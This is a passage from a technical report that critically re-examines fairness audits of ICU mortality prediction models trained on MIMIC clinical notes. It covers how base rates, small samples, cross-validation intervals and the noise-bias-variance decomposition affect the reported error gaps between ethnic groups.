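The model's inputs were the 10,000 TF-IDF word values described earlier. They did not include the ethnicity field, although a note may mention a patient's ethnicity. On the quarter of patients held out for testing, Chen and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.81 for all five groups together. They also reported Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.11, depending on the group, and described the model as well calibrated.

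To compare the groups, they switched to five-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other four and tested it on that part. The results therefore include every patient, which matters for small groups.

Chen and colleagues ran two significance tests on the losses. The first, an analysis of variance (ANOVA), compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. It gave p < 0.001, meaning that if all five groups had the same true loss, chance would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand tries. ANOVA doesn't identify which groups differ, so they used Tukey's range test to compare the ten possible pairs. Ten separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm fairly often, so Tukey's test widens the confidence intervals to keep the chance of any false alarm among the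 ten pairs at 5%.

The "Other" group had the highest loss and Hispanic patients had the lowest, with plotted losses between roughly 0.16 and 0.22. Relatively few of the intervals overlapped. Chen and colleagues remark that the smaller groups "tend towards extremes". White patients were by far the largest group but did not have the lowest loss, which at first sight counts against the idea that a model works best for the group that supplies most of its training data.

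The "Other" group probably consists mostly of patients of unknown ethnicity, so the largest gap in the audit is probably not between two ethnic groups.

### A loss without a threshold

Chen and colleagues used a *generalized* zero-one loss, based on *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017). This loss needs no threshold. Each patient contributes the distance between the predicted risk and the outcome, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.8 if they die and 0.2 if they survive. If these were ordinary zero-one losses, the model would be wrong more often than a rule that predicted survival for everyone, because only 13.8% of the cohort died.

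Pleiss and colleagues define error rates in the same way. The generalized FNR is the average of 1 minus the predicted risk among patients who died, and the generalized FPR is the average predicted risk among survivors. With p as the base rate, the loss is

loss = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR.

In the earlier example of 100 invented patients, the 14 deaths add 10.15 to the total and the 86 survivors also add 10.15. The loss is therefore 20.3 ÷ 100, or about 0.20. The two contributions are equal because the model is calibrated, and p × FNR equals (1 − p) × FPR for any calibrated model.

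The error rates in the 2018 appendix are very probably of this generalized kind too. The plotted FNRs run from about 0.55 to 0.70 and the FPRs from about 0.09 to 0.13. With middle values of 0.62 and 0.11, deaths contribute 0.138 × 0.62 = 0.086 to the loss and survivors contribute 0.862 × 0.11 = 0.095. These are nearly equal, as they should be for calibrated risks, and their sum of 0.18 is within the plotted range of losses. If so, an FNR of 0.62 means that the patients who died had received an average predicted risk of 38%, not that the model missed 62% of the deaths.

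For a calibrated model, the generalized loss is also twice the Brier score. Among patients with a risk of r, the average loss is r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r), while the average squared error is r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r). Chen and colleagues judged calibration by the Brier score and note that better calibration went together with lower prediction error. For a model close to calibration, this follows from the arithmetic and adds no separate evidence.

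The Brier score is also a poor test of calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of a patient whose true risk is 10%. Predicting 20% instead of 10% raises the expected score by only 0.01. If the true risk were 20% and the model predicted it perfectly, the expected score would be 0.07 higher than for a perfect prediction of 10%. Hoessly therefore warns against comparing Brier scores between populations with different rates of the outcome. A model could overstate the risk of every Hispanic patient by ten percentage points and still have a score within the published range.

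### What the death rates alone would produce

Two rules that ignore the notes show how much of the gap could come from base rates. The first predicts survival for everyone, so its error in each group is the group's death rate. The second gives every patient their group's death rate, p, as the predicted risk. The loss is then 1 − p for each patient who dies and p for each survivor. Since a share p of patients die and a share 1 − p survive, the generalized loss is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

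| Group | Error if everyone is predicted to survive | Generalized loss if everyone gets the group's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 18.4% | 0.300 |
| Asian | 14.2% | 0.244 |
| White | 13.4% | 0.232 |
| Black | 10.9% | 0.194 |
| Hispanic | 10.3% | 0.185 |

Both rules reproduce the main features of the published result, with "Other" at the top, Hispanic patients at the bottom and White patients in the middle. The second rule also produces a wider spread (0.115) than the model did. The ranking is therefore not evidence that the notes or the model work less well for one group than another. It also can't refute the idea that the largest group benefits most from training, because White patients would have a middling loss whether or not that idea is true.

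Equalizing the losses might not be possible. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated model can have a higher loss than one that predicts the base rate for everyone, so the loss for Hispanic patients can't exceed 0.185 without breaking calibration. If the loss for "Other" was around 0.21, near the top of the plotted range, then even predicting the base rate for every Hispanic patient would give a lower loss than the real model had for "Other".

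A peer reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues responded to the model's lower error for Hispanic cancer patients by pointing out that a group can be easier to classify simply because its base rate is closer to zero or one. The reviewer also objected to calling a difference in loss "discrimination", arguing that a classifier that predicts who will become a quarterback in the National Football League would make more errors for men than for women, because no woman has ever played in the league, but nobody would call that discrimination.

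In a rebuttal that the reviewer quotes, Chen and colleagues said race-related differences in error could still be a cause for concern, depending on how people used the classifier. That is true, but zero-one loss is still a poor way to compare groups, because it usually rises with a group's death rate even when the risk estimates are well calibrated. This objection applies less to a difference in FNR, which compares only patients who died.

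Chen and colleagues answer the point about base rates by comparing Black and Hispanic patients, who have "very different error rates despite similar base rates" (10.9% and 10.3%). This is their best argument, because assigning every patient their group's base rate would produce a gap in error rates of only 0.009 between these two groups, so a much larger gap must have another cause.

Chance may explain the gap in loss between Hispanic and Black patients. The published Brier scores and losses imply that individual losses have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, because their variance equals the Brier score minus the square of the average loss. With 832 Hispanic and 2,327 Black patients, the 95% margin for the difference is then about 0.016, or 0.022 after allowing for ten comparisons. A gap of 0.03 would therefore be convincing evidence of a real difference, unlike one of 0.015. Even a real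 gap wouldn't prove a fault in the model, because deaths in one group may be harder to predict from any notes. Chen and colleagues call this component of error noise.

A better comparison would measure how much the model improves on the base-rate prediction in each group, but the published figures are inconclusive. If Hispanic patients have the lowest Brier score and "Other" the highest, the model improves on the base rate by 35% for Hispanic patients (0.06 against 0.092) and by 27% for "Other" (0.11 against 0.150). Using the losses of about 0.165 and 0.21 instead, the improvements are 11% and 30%, which reverses the order. The Brier scores may also come from the single test quarter, where a few more or fewer deaths among Hispanic patients would noticeably change their score.

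### How similar error rates can produce different losses

According to the captions in the appendix, only Asian patients have a different false negative rate, and many of the intervals for the false positive rate overlap. This is compatible with the clear differences in loss, because the loss combines the two error rates in proportions that depend on how many patients die.

Suppose that every group had an FNR of exactly 0.62 and an FPR of exactly 0.11. The model would then satisfy equalized odds in its generalized form. The losses would nevertheless be:

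- Other: 0.184 × 0.62 + 0.816 × 0.11 = 0.204
- Asian: 0.142 × 0.62 + 0.858 × 0.11 = 0.182
- White: 0.134 × 0.62 + 0.866 × 0.11 = 0.178
- Black: 0.109 × 0.62 + 0.891 × 0.11 = 0.166
- Hispanic: 0.103 × 0.62 + 0.897 × 0.11 = 0.163

The model's average loss is 0.62 for patients who die and 0.11 for survivors, so each extra percentage point in a group's death rate adds about 0.005 to its average loss. Differences in death rate alone give a spread of 0.04 between groups, which is most of the published range.

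The FNR is also estimated less precisely than the loss, because it uses only the one in seven patients who died, whereas the loss uses every patient. Its intervals are therefore wider and overlap more easily, so overlap doesn't prove that the true rates are equal. The appendix results are consistent with equal error rates in most groups, but also with moderate differences.

Asian patients have a low FNR and a high FPR, as happens when a model predicts higher risks for everyone in a group. The two effects partly cancel in the loss. With an illustrative FNR of 0.56 and FPR of 0.125, the loss for Asian patients would be 0.187, only slightly above the 0.182 they would have with the common error rates. But their average predicted risk would be 0.142 × 0.44 + 0.858 × 0.125 = 17.0%, well above their actual death rate of 14.2%.

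Base rates don't easily explain the result for Asian patients. In a calibrated model, a group's FNR and FPR rise and fall together as long as its base rate stays the same. Asian patients died at close to the same rate as White patients, so their markedly lower FNR and higher FPR suggest that the model overestimated their risk. If so, a doctor using it would get more false alarms about Asian patients but miss fewer of their deaths. However, the result is based on very few deaths.

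### The number of deaths behind each rate

The test quarter would contain only about 21 deaths each among Asian and Hispanic patients. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of deaths. With 21 deaths, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so an observed FNR of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 71%.

| Group | Deaths in the test quarter | Margin for the FNR | Deaths in the whole cohort | Margin for the FNR |
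|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | ±21 points | 83 | ±11 points |
| Hispanic | 21 | ±21 points | 86 | ±11 points |
| Black | 64 | ±12 points | 254 | ±6 points |
| Other | 173 | ±7 points | 692 | ±4 points |
| White | 616 | ±4 points | 2,463 | ±2 points |

These margins apply to yes-or-no predictions. The generalized FNR is an average of graded risks, which vary less from patient to patient, so its margins may be only about half as wide. This helps explain how the published intervals fit on an axis that covers little more than 15 points. Clinical alarms, however, usually depend on a threshold, so the wider margins apply to them.

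Small samples limit what an audit can detect. If a model misses 60% of deaths overall, it should miss 12 or 13 in a group with 21 deaths. The difference would be significant only if the model missed seven or fewer, or 18 or more. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) similarly argues that a test with only a few samples may be unable to establish bias in how often a model gives each group an unfavourable prediction, however large the observed gap is.

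Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, write that auditors have had little guidance on how much data they need. By a standard calculation, an audit would need about 190 deaths in the smaller group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in FNR from a much larger group. At a death rate of 10.3%, the test set alone would need about 1,850 Hispanic patients, but the whole cohort has 832.

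Noise can also create an apparent gap between groups with the same true error rate. Chen and colleagues measure the gap between two groups as an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so random errors don't average out to zero. If two groups had 21 deaths each and the same true FNR of 60%, their measured FNRs would differ by 12 percentage points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes this upward bias in summary measures that combine many groups. It also finds that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, often gives intervals that miss the true disparity. Chen and colleagues recommend resampling methods such as the bootstrap when data are scarce, but these can't be relied on to fix this for small groups.

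The same noise tends to put the smallest groups at the top or bottom of a ranking. This may have contributed to the pattern Chen and colleagues noticed, but the "Other" group, with 3,761 patients, is too large for noise to explain its position.

### What the cross-validation intervals cover

Cross-validation intervals reflect how much the results vary from fold to fold, and they tend to be too narrow because the folds aren't independent. With five folds, any two models share three-quarters of their training patients, and each patient is used for both training and testing. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, demonstrate the effect with an L1-penalised logistic regression, the same type of model as in the 2018 audit. In their simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss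 it only 10% of the time, the intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide.

The problem also occurs in larger samples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared AUC intervals from five-fold cross-validation with results on held-out data for about 1,800 datasets. For logistic regression, nominal 95% intervals contained the held-out value only 56% of the time. Wider intervals, which use the t-distribution to allow for the small number of folds, contained it 72% of the time.

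Neither study tested differences between groups, which may be less affected. The same five models make the predictions for every group, so a flaw that raises all groups' errors equally cancels out in a comparison. The difference in loss between "Other" and Hispanic patients is almost certainly real in any case, because the difference in their death rates is far too large to be due to chance. Narrow intervals matter more when the conclusion depends on a small difference, as it does for Black and Hispanic patients.

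Bates and colleagues also show that cross-validation estimates the average error of a training method better than it estimates the error of one finished model. They prove this for ordinary linear regression and observe it more widely. A hospital would use a single model, whose errors for a small group could differ noticeably from the average.

Wider intervals would still miss some uncertainty, because all five folds come from the same hospital and years and use the same patient selection rules and ethnic categories. Separating patients of unknown ethnicity from the "Other" group, or using the model at another hospital, could change that group's results by much more than they vary between folds. For neural models, results also vary with the random seed used in training.

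### The 2019 follow-up

Irene Chen studied the same cohort again a year later with Peter Szolovits and Marzyeh Ghassemi. They again used L1-penalised logistic regression, but with 5,000 words and a fixed penalty. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, using 50 random splits. The AUC was 0.84 with the notes alone and 0.85 with age, race, gender and type of insurance added. The 2018 AUC was 0.81, and the improvement may come from the larger training set, since the later model used fewer words.

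The follow-up reports significant gaps by gender and insurance in the error rate for predicting death in the ICU. The rate was higher for women than for men, and much higher for patients with public insurance than for those with private insurance. The follow-up measures error with zero-one loss, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Chen and colleagues note that publicly insured patients had a higher death rate.

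In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, which predicted readmission to a psychiatric hospital within 30 days, privately insured patients had both the higher readmission rate and the higher error rate. So in both settings, the insurance group with the higher base rate also had the higher error rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that notes capture outcomes better for the group that uses a setting more regularly, meaning publicly insured patients in the ICU and privately insured ones in the psychiatric hospital. But those groups had the higher error rates, which is evidence against this explanation, and the difference in base rates is a simpler one.

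The 50 splits reuse the same patients, each of whom appears in about ten of the test sets, so the results are not independent. If a significance test treats them as independent, going from 50 splits to 200 would halve the width of the confidence intervals without adding any patients.

On race, the follow-up is inconsistent:

- In the abstract and introduction, Chen and colleagues claim significant differences in ICU error rates only for gender and insurance.
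- In the results, they state that differences between racial groups "were also observed", and cite the 2018 paper for this.
- In the closing discussion, they write that they showed significant differences for "race, gender, and insurance type".

The follow-up's charts of ICU errors cover gender and insurance. Its only chart of errors by race is for psychiatric readmission, where Black patients had the highest error rate but the differences weren't significant. It therefore shouldn't count as a second demonstration of ethnic gaps in predicting ICU deaths. It would be weak confirmation anyway, because it uses the same patients.

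The paper's new evidence on race concerns the content of the notes. Chen and colleagues fitted a topic model with 50 topics and calculated how prominent each topic was in each group's notes. The values can be read roughly as shares of the text, so an average topic would score 0.02.

| Topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
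| Kidney problems | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Liver problems | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

Kidney problems were about four times as prominent in the notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, and cancer was most prominent among Asian patients. Chen and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with known differences in disease between the groups, so they don't necessarily reflect biased writing. The mix of illnesses in the model's data therefore differed between groups. One speculative explanation for part of the high FPR among Asian patients is that words about cancer raise the predicted risk. The 2018 study found that the gaps between groups varied with the topic of the notes and were especially large for cancer.

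## Theory of where the gaps come from

Differences in death rates can produce most of the gap in loss between the five groups, but they cannot be used to identify which errors could be fixed. For that, Chen and colleagues offer a theorem that splits a group's expected error into three parts: noise, which no model could avoid with the same inputs; bias, which comes from the type of model; and variance, which comes from the particular patients in the training data. The gap between two groups splits in the same way. They conclude that developers should usually respond to unequal errors by collecting more or better data, because constraining a model to treat groups equally tends to make it less accurate.

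### Noise, bias and variance

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of patients, and asking every version about one patient. The *main prediction* is the answer that most versions give. The *optimal prediction* is the best answer anyone could give from that patient's notes: "dies" if more than half of all patients with the same notes die, and "survives" otherwise. Chen and colleagues adapted both ideas from Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*. For zero-one loss, the three terms are:

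- **Noise (N)**, the chance that the optimal prediction is wrong.
- **Bias (B)**, which is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 if they agree.
- **Variance (V)**, the share of versions that disagree with the main prediction.

The patient's expected error is

error = c₁ × N + B + c₂ × V.

The weight c₁ is twice the share of versions that make the optimal prediction, minus 1. The weight c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it isn't.

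Suppose a patient's true risk of death is 0.3, and 8 of 10 training samples yield a model that predicts survival. Survival is both the main and the optimal prediction, so the bias is 0. The noise is 0.3, with a weight of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the variance is 0.2, with a weight of 1. The expected error is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. A direct count gives the same result. Eight of the ten models are wrong if the patient dies, and the other two are wrong if the patient survives, so the error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

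The weights are needed because a version that departs from the optimal prediction is right whenever the optimal prediction is wrong. Variance can even reduce the error. If the true risk were 0.7 and 8 of 10 versions still predicted survival, the bias would be 1, both weights would be negative, and the error would be −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62. If all ten versions predicted survival, the error would rise to 0.70. In a longer version of the paper, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos suggests that this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often work well with little data.

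Averaging the weighted terms over all patients in a group gives the group's noise, bias and variance. For groups 0 and 1, the gap is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The theorem also covers the false negative and false positive rates. Reducing variance makes yes-or-no predictions more accurate overall, but it can make a model worse at finding the patients who die. In the first example, if the patient dies, the versions miss the death 80% of the time. With unlimited data, they might all predict survival. The expected error would then fall from 0.38 to 0.30, but the false negative rate for such patients would rise from 80% to 100%.

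The theorem also fits the main mortality results imperfectly, because they use the generalized loss, which is calculated from graded risks. That loss equals the ordinary zero-one loss of a model that randomly predicts death with probability equal to the predicted risk. A model that gave the patient above the correct risk of 30% would have a loss of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The formula would attribute 0.30 of this to variance, although more data could not improve the estimate. The squared error is easier to interpret, because both weights are 1 and a perfect risk estimate has no bias or variance.

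### Unequal noise and the remedies

Chen and colleagues use the theorem to prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors in both only if it gets new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. For the gap to be zero, the differences in bias and variance must exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best possible model has no bias or variance.

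In the invented example from the first part of this report, 20% of patients die in group A and 8% in group B. No patient has a predicted risk above 50%, so "survives" is an optimal prediction for everyone, and the noise in each group equals its death rate. Without new information, the only way to equalize the zero-one loss is to add 12 percentage points of errors in group B. Randomizing some predictions would do this, but Chen and colleagues reject it as ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as severity scoring. Under zero-one loss, different death rates can be enough to make the noise unequal, even if the inputs are no worse for one group than for the other.

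Noise can also have a human cause. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses a model that relies on a clinician's action as a sign of the outcome. In its example, the sign is right 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A model trained equally on both, without knowing who belongs to which, learns to trust it 75% of the time. Its expected squared error works out as follows:

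- In the first group, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of noise plus (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 of bias gives 0.1125.
- In the second group, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of noise plus (0.60 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 of bias gives 0.2625.

All of the gap is noise, and the second figure is worse than the 0.25 the model would score by giving everyone a 50% risk. The values are hypothetical, but the mechanism could easily apply to nursing notes, which contain many such judgements. If nurses read the condition of one group's patients less accurately, the resulting errors would count as noise under the theorem.

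Each term has its own remedy.

| Term that differs | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple for the pattern in one group | Another type of model |
| Variance | One group has few patients, or patients who vary more | More patients |
| Noise | The inputs predict the outcome less well in one group | More variables |

Training a separate model for each group to reduce bias can raise error rates, because each model is trained on data from fewer people. Chen and colleagues found this in preliminary tests.

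### How the gaps change with more patients

To find out whether more patients would help, Chen and colleagues used learning curves, which show how a model's error changes with the size of its training set. They assume that for large enough training sets the curve follows an inverse power law,

error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training patients. The first term shrinks as n grows. The constant δ is the floor, made up of the noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data.

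For example, if α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.15, the error is 0.19 with 2,500 patients, 0.17 with 10,000 and 0.16 with 40,000. Halving the avoidable part of the error therefore takes four times as many patients. If a second group has α = 4 and the same floor, the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 and then 0.01. If its floor is 0.18 instead, the gap never gets below 0.03. The paper's appendix shows that two such curves can cross twice, so a gap can close and open again.

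Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the MIMIC-III notes of increasingly large subsets of the patients. They ran 50 trials and held out at least 20% of the data for testing. As the training set grew, the loss fell in every group and seemed to level off, and power laws fitted the curves well. The only result they report about the gaps is that some of the differences between pairs of groups got smaller.

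This modestly supports the idea that more data makes errors more equal. Their results for predicting income from census data are more detailed, and also mixed. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. They estimate that with unlimited data, the gap in false negative rates would be about 0.04 and the gap in false positive rates about 0.08. But the false positive rates they measured, 0.111 for men and 0.033 for women, already differ by 0.08, so by their estimate more data would not narrow that gap.

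These curves describe what happens when every group grows in proportion, not when a study recruits more patients from one small group. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of enlarging one group only on book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and raising their share of the training data cut the error for them to well below the error for books by men.

### Error by disease topic

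To find where extra variables might help, Chen and colleagues looked for kinds of patients whose error rates differed especially widely between ethnic groups. They fitted a topic model with 50 topics to the notes and used yes-or-no predictions to calculate an error rate for each topic in each group. A patient whose notes were 40% about cancer counted four times as much towards the cancer error rate as one whose notes were 10% about it.

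The table shows the error rates (in %) for the five topics that varied most between groups, and for one of the five that varied least.

| Topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other | Spread | Spread without "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 5.9 | 8.4 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.7 |
| Lymphoma | 34.3 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Bowel and abdomen | 16.6 | 11.8 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
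| Cancer | 21.6 | 25.4 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| "Cardiac" | 5.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 6.2 |
| Pacemakers and heart rhythm | 8.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

Among cancer patients, the rates range from 12.3% to 30.2%. Without "Other", which probably consists mostly of patients of unknown ethnicity, the top of the range drops to 25.4%. In the topic labelled "cardiac", the range narrows from 3.8–20.4% to 3.8–10.0%. "Other" has the highest rate in nine of the ten topics that Chen and colleagues list. The exception is lymphoma, where leaving out "Other" does not change the range.

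The label "cardiac" is also doubtful. That topic's top words include "carotid", "aneurysm" and "vertebral", which suggest the arteries of the neck and brain. The topic with "pacemaker", "ccu" (a cardiac care unit) and "amiodarone" (a drug for irregular heartbeats) is much more clearly about the heart, and its error rates hardly differ between the named groups.

Chance probably exaggerates the remaining differences. In the 2019 follow-up, cancer made up about 1.5% of the text on Hispanic patients, equivalent to only 12 people whose notes were entirely about cancer, although the effective sample is larger because many patients contribute a little. The topics in the table are also the ones with the largest differences among 50, and picking the extremes of many noisy comparisons tends to overstate the differences.

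Chen and colleagues then drew learning curves for the cancer topic and estimated that more data would not reduce the error. They recommend collecting more variables instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed patient history. But a flat curve only suggests that variance is not the main problem. The remaining error combines noise and bias, and some of it could arise because the model ignores word order, in which case the remedy would be another type of model.

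### Estimating the terms

Choosing the right remedy requires knowing which term causes the gap. Variance is the easiest to estimate, by resampling the training data. Noise is much harder to estimate because it depends on the best possible model, which nobody has. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that, for this reason, researchers often cannot estimate noise or bias directly.

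Chen and colleagues used several standard methods to estimate the noise for men in the income data. Two of the methods gave ranges that don't overlap, 0.10 to 0.19 and 0.001 to 0.040, although the data had only 105 variables. The mortality model had 10,000 variables, and the paper gives no estimate of noise for it.

Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by comparing two models on the same patients, so that the noise cancels out and any change in the gap comes from bias or variance. The noise cancels exactly with squared error, but with zero-one loss the weight of the noise term depends on the model. In the first example, the term contributes 0.18 to the error, but it would contribute 0.30 if all ten versions predicted survival.

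Newer methods estimate noise from soft labels, which give the probability of an outcome instead of a yes or no. According to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), earlier versions needed either exact probabilities that "only an oracle would know" or an average of several labels for each case. ICU deaths can't be averaged this way because each patient has only one outcome. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes a recent method that works with distorted probabilities as long as their order is right. Using it for ICU deaths would first require ranking the patients correctly by their true risk.

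Extrapolating a learning curve to its floor is another option, but an unreliable one. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the estimated floor depended heavily on how much data they used. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) found no definitive evidence that power laws describe such curves better than the alternatives. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested many types of model on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, for instance because the error rose with more data. Formulas fitted these curves less well. For logistic regression, the share was only 5.3%, so the mortality model's overall curve may well not have this problem. A gap between groups is harder to predict because it is the difference between two extrapolations, one of which may come from a small group.

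### Adding variables

Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) tested whether new variables help in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*. They linked patients in MIMIC-IV to public data on social determinants of health, such as income, education, housing and transport, in the areas where the patients lived. The cohort was 42,665 adult ICU patients who had spent at least three days in hospital. They trained three types of model on measurements, on parts of the discharge notes, and on both, with and without the social data.

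Yang and colleagues found that social data did not improve the AUC for any of the three outcomes they predicted, including death in hospital. Social data alone gave an AUC below 0.60. When they added one of the three social databases to all the hospital data, the average calibration error for in-hospital death fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false positive rate from 0.09 to 0.04, but the model also missed more of the deaths. One would expect fewer false positives and more missed deaths from a model that simply predicts lower risks, so this isn't good evidence that the social variables reduced noise.

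Adding social data had mixed effects in smaller groups of patients. Among Black patients with diabetes, it significantly improved calibration, false positives or recall (the share of deaths or other outcomes that the model correctly predicts) in seven comparisons and worsened them in seven. Among diabetic patients over 75, it improved them in five comparisons and worsened them in one.

This is a weak test of the remedy because the data describe areas, not individuals. One of the databases contained only 56 distinct sets of values for the whole cohort, so thousands of patients had identical entries. The laboratory results that Chen and colleagues recommend are more likely to improve accuracy, since measurements alone predicted death well in the study by Hsu and colleagues, but better accuracy would not necessarily narrow the gaps between ethnic groups.

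### Adding patients

Adding more patients helps only if their records are sound. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in the labels from their analysis. Death in hospital is a more objective label than most, but more records of the same kind would repeat any distortion from hospice transfers or decisions to stop treatment. Removing data can be better than adding it. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that including more patients who had not followed their treatment made predictions less accurate and widened the gaps between Black and other patients, while leaving these patients out narrowed the gaps.

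The learning curves also assume that new patients come from the same population as the old ones, but a hospital that has already used all its records has to get more from elsewhere. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested the effect of adding outside data when predicting ICU deaths from measurements at 12 hospitals in the eICU database. They trained a model on 1,500 patients from one hospital, then added patients from the three hospitals with the most similar data. (Irene Chen, the third author, also led the 2018 study.)

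At hospital 443, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst racial group shrank from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, it grew from 0.198 to 0.448, even though the overall AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.855. Shen and colleagues attribute the second result to small samples, which is plausible because 96% of the patients at hospital 199 were White and only 42 of 2,529 were Black. The same caution should apply to the improvement at hospital 443, where some groups were also tiny.

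Evidence from medical imaging is similarly mixed. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-off group in 43% of cases. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026), switching to racially balanced training data significantly changed the racial gap in false positive rates in only 15 of 78 comparisons, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight.

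Tan, Shen and Irene Chen (2026) ran the most direct test in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. They started with 1,000 patients from each of the same 12 eICU hospitals and added up to 1,000 more. At hospital 458, adding data from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but almost always reduced it for the "Other" group. Some groups did worse even when the new patients came from the same hospital, where the 2018 argument should work best. With logistic regression, neither the number of patients added from a group nor the group's share of the training data predicted whether its accuracy would improve. Averaged over the hospitals, the best choice of additional data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

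Tan and colleagues found that the difference between the predicted and actual number of deaths in a group was a better guide. This relationship is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts 30 deaths in a group with 10 must be wrong at least 20 times. It still gives developers a practical reason to check a group's death rate in new data before adding that data.

They repeated the experiment on what they describe as MIMIC-IV, using diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results, and again found no significant relationship between adding patients from a group and the model's accuracy for that group. But the cohort they list has 25,879 patients, and the size of each ethnic group is within one person of that in the 2018 study. Either they reused the MIMIC-III cohort or they printed the wrong patient table. If they reused it, the experiment gave no clear support to the argument for collecting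 more patients, even in the cohort that first prompted it, although this time the model did not use clinical notes. Their tables also assign the same changes in accuracy to different groups, so the figures for individual groups are unreliable.

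## Later audits with newer models and other data

The 2018 audit tested one simple kind of model, logistic regression on word frequencies. Later audits cover neural networks, some using notes and others using tables of measurements, and one audit includes a second hospital. They disagree about which ethnic group the models perform worst for. The largest audit of notes found the worst performance for Hispanic patients and the "Other" group, an audit of measurements found it for Black patients, and another audit found only small differences between groups. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure and threshold, and from who counts as "Other".

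### BERT on 57 tasks

Zhang and colleagues started from SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the notes in MIMIC-III. They then used it to predict 57 outcomes, only one of which was death in hospital. The other 56 were diagnoses, made up of 25 conditions, such as shock and chronic kidney disease, and three broad categories ("any acute", "any chronic" and "any disease"), each predicted twice, once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note.

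A small neural network predicted risk from BERT's output, the patient's age and three severity scores, so the predictions did not depend on text alone. For each outcome, Zhang's team chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

The researchers preferred recall (1 minus the false negative rate) as their measure. They compared each ethnic group with whichever other group differed from it most. To judge significance, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times and checked whether the 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. They also counted the significant gaps again after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results.

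| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Of these, in the group's favour | Significant after correction | Of these, in the group's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Black | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Asian | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The appendix gives an overall AUC of 0.867 for death in hospital but no breakdown by ethnic group. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the mortality model missed more deaths in one group than in another, or even whether mortality was among the tasks with a significant gap.

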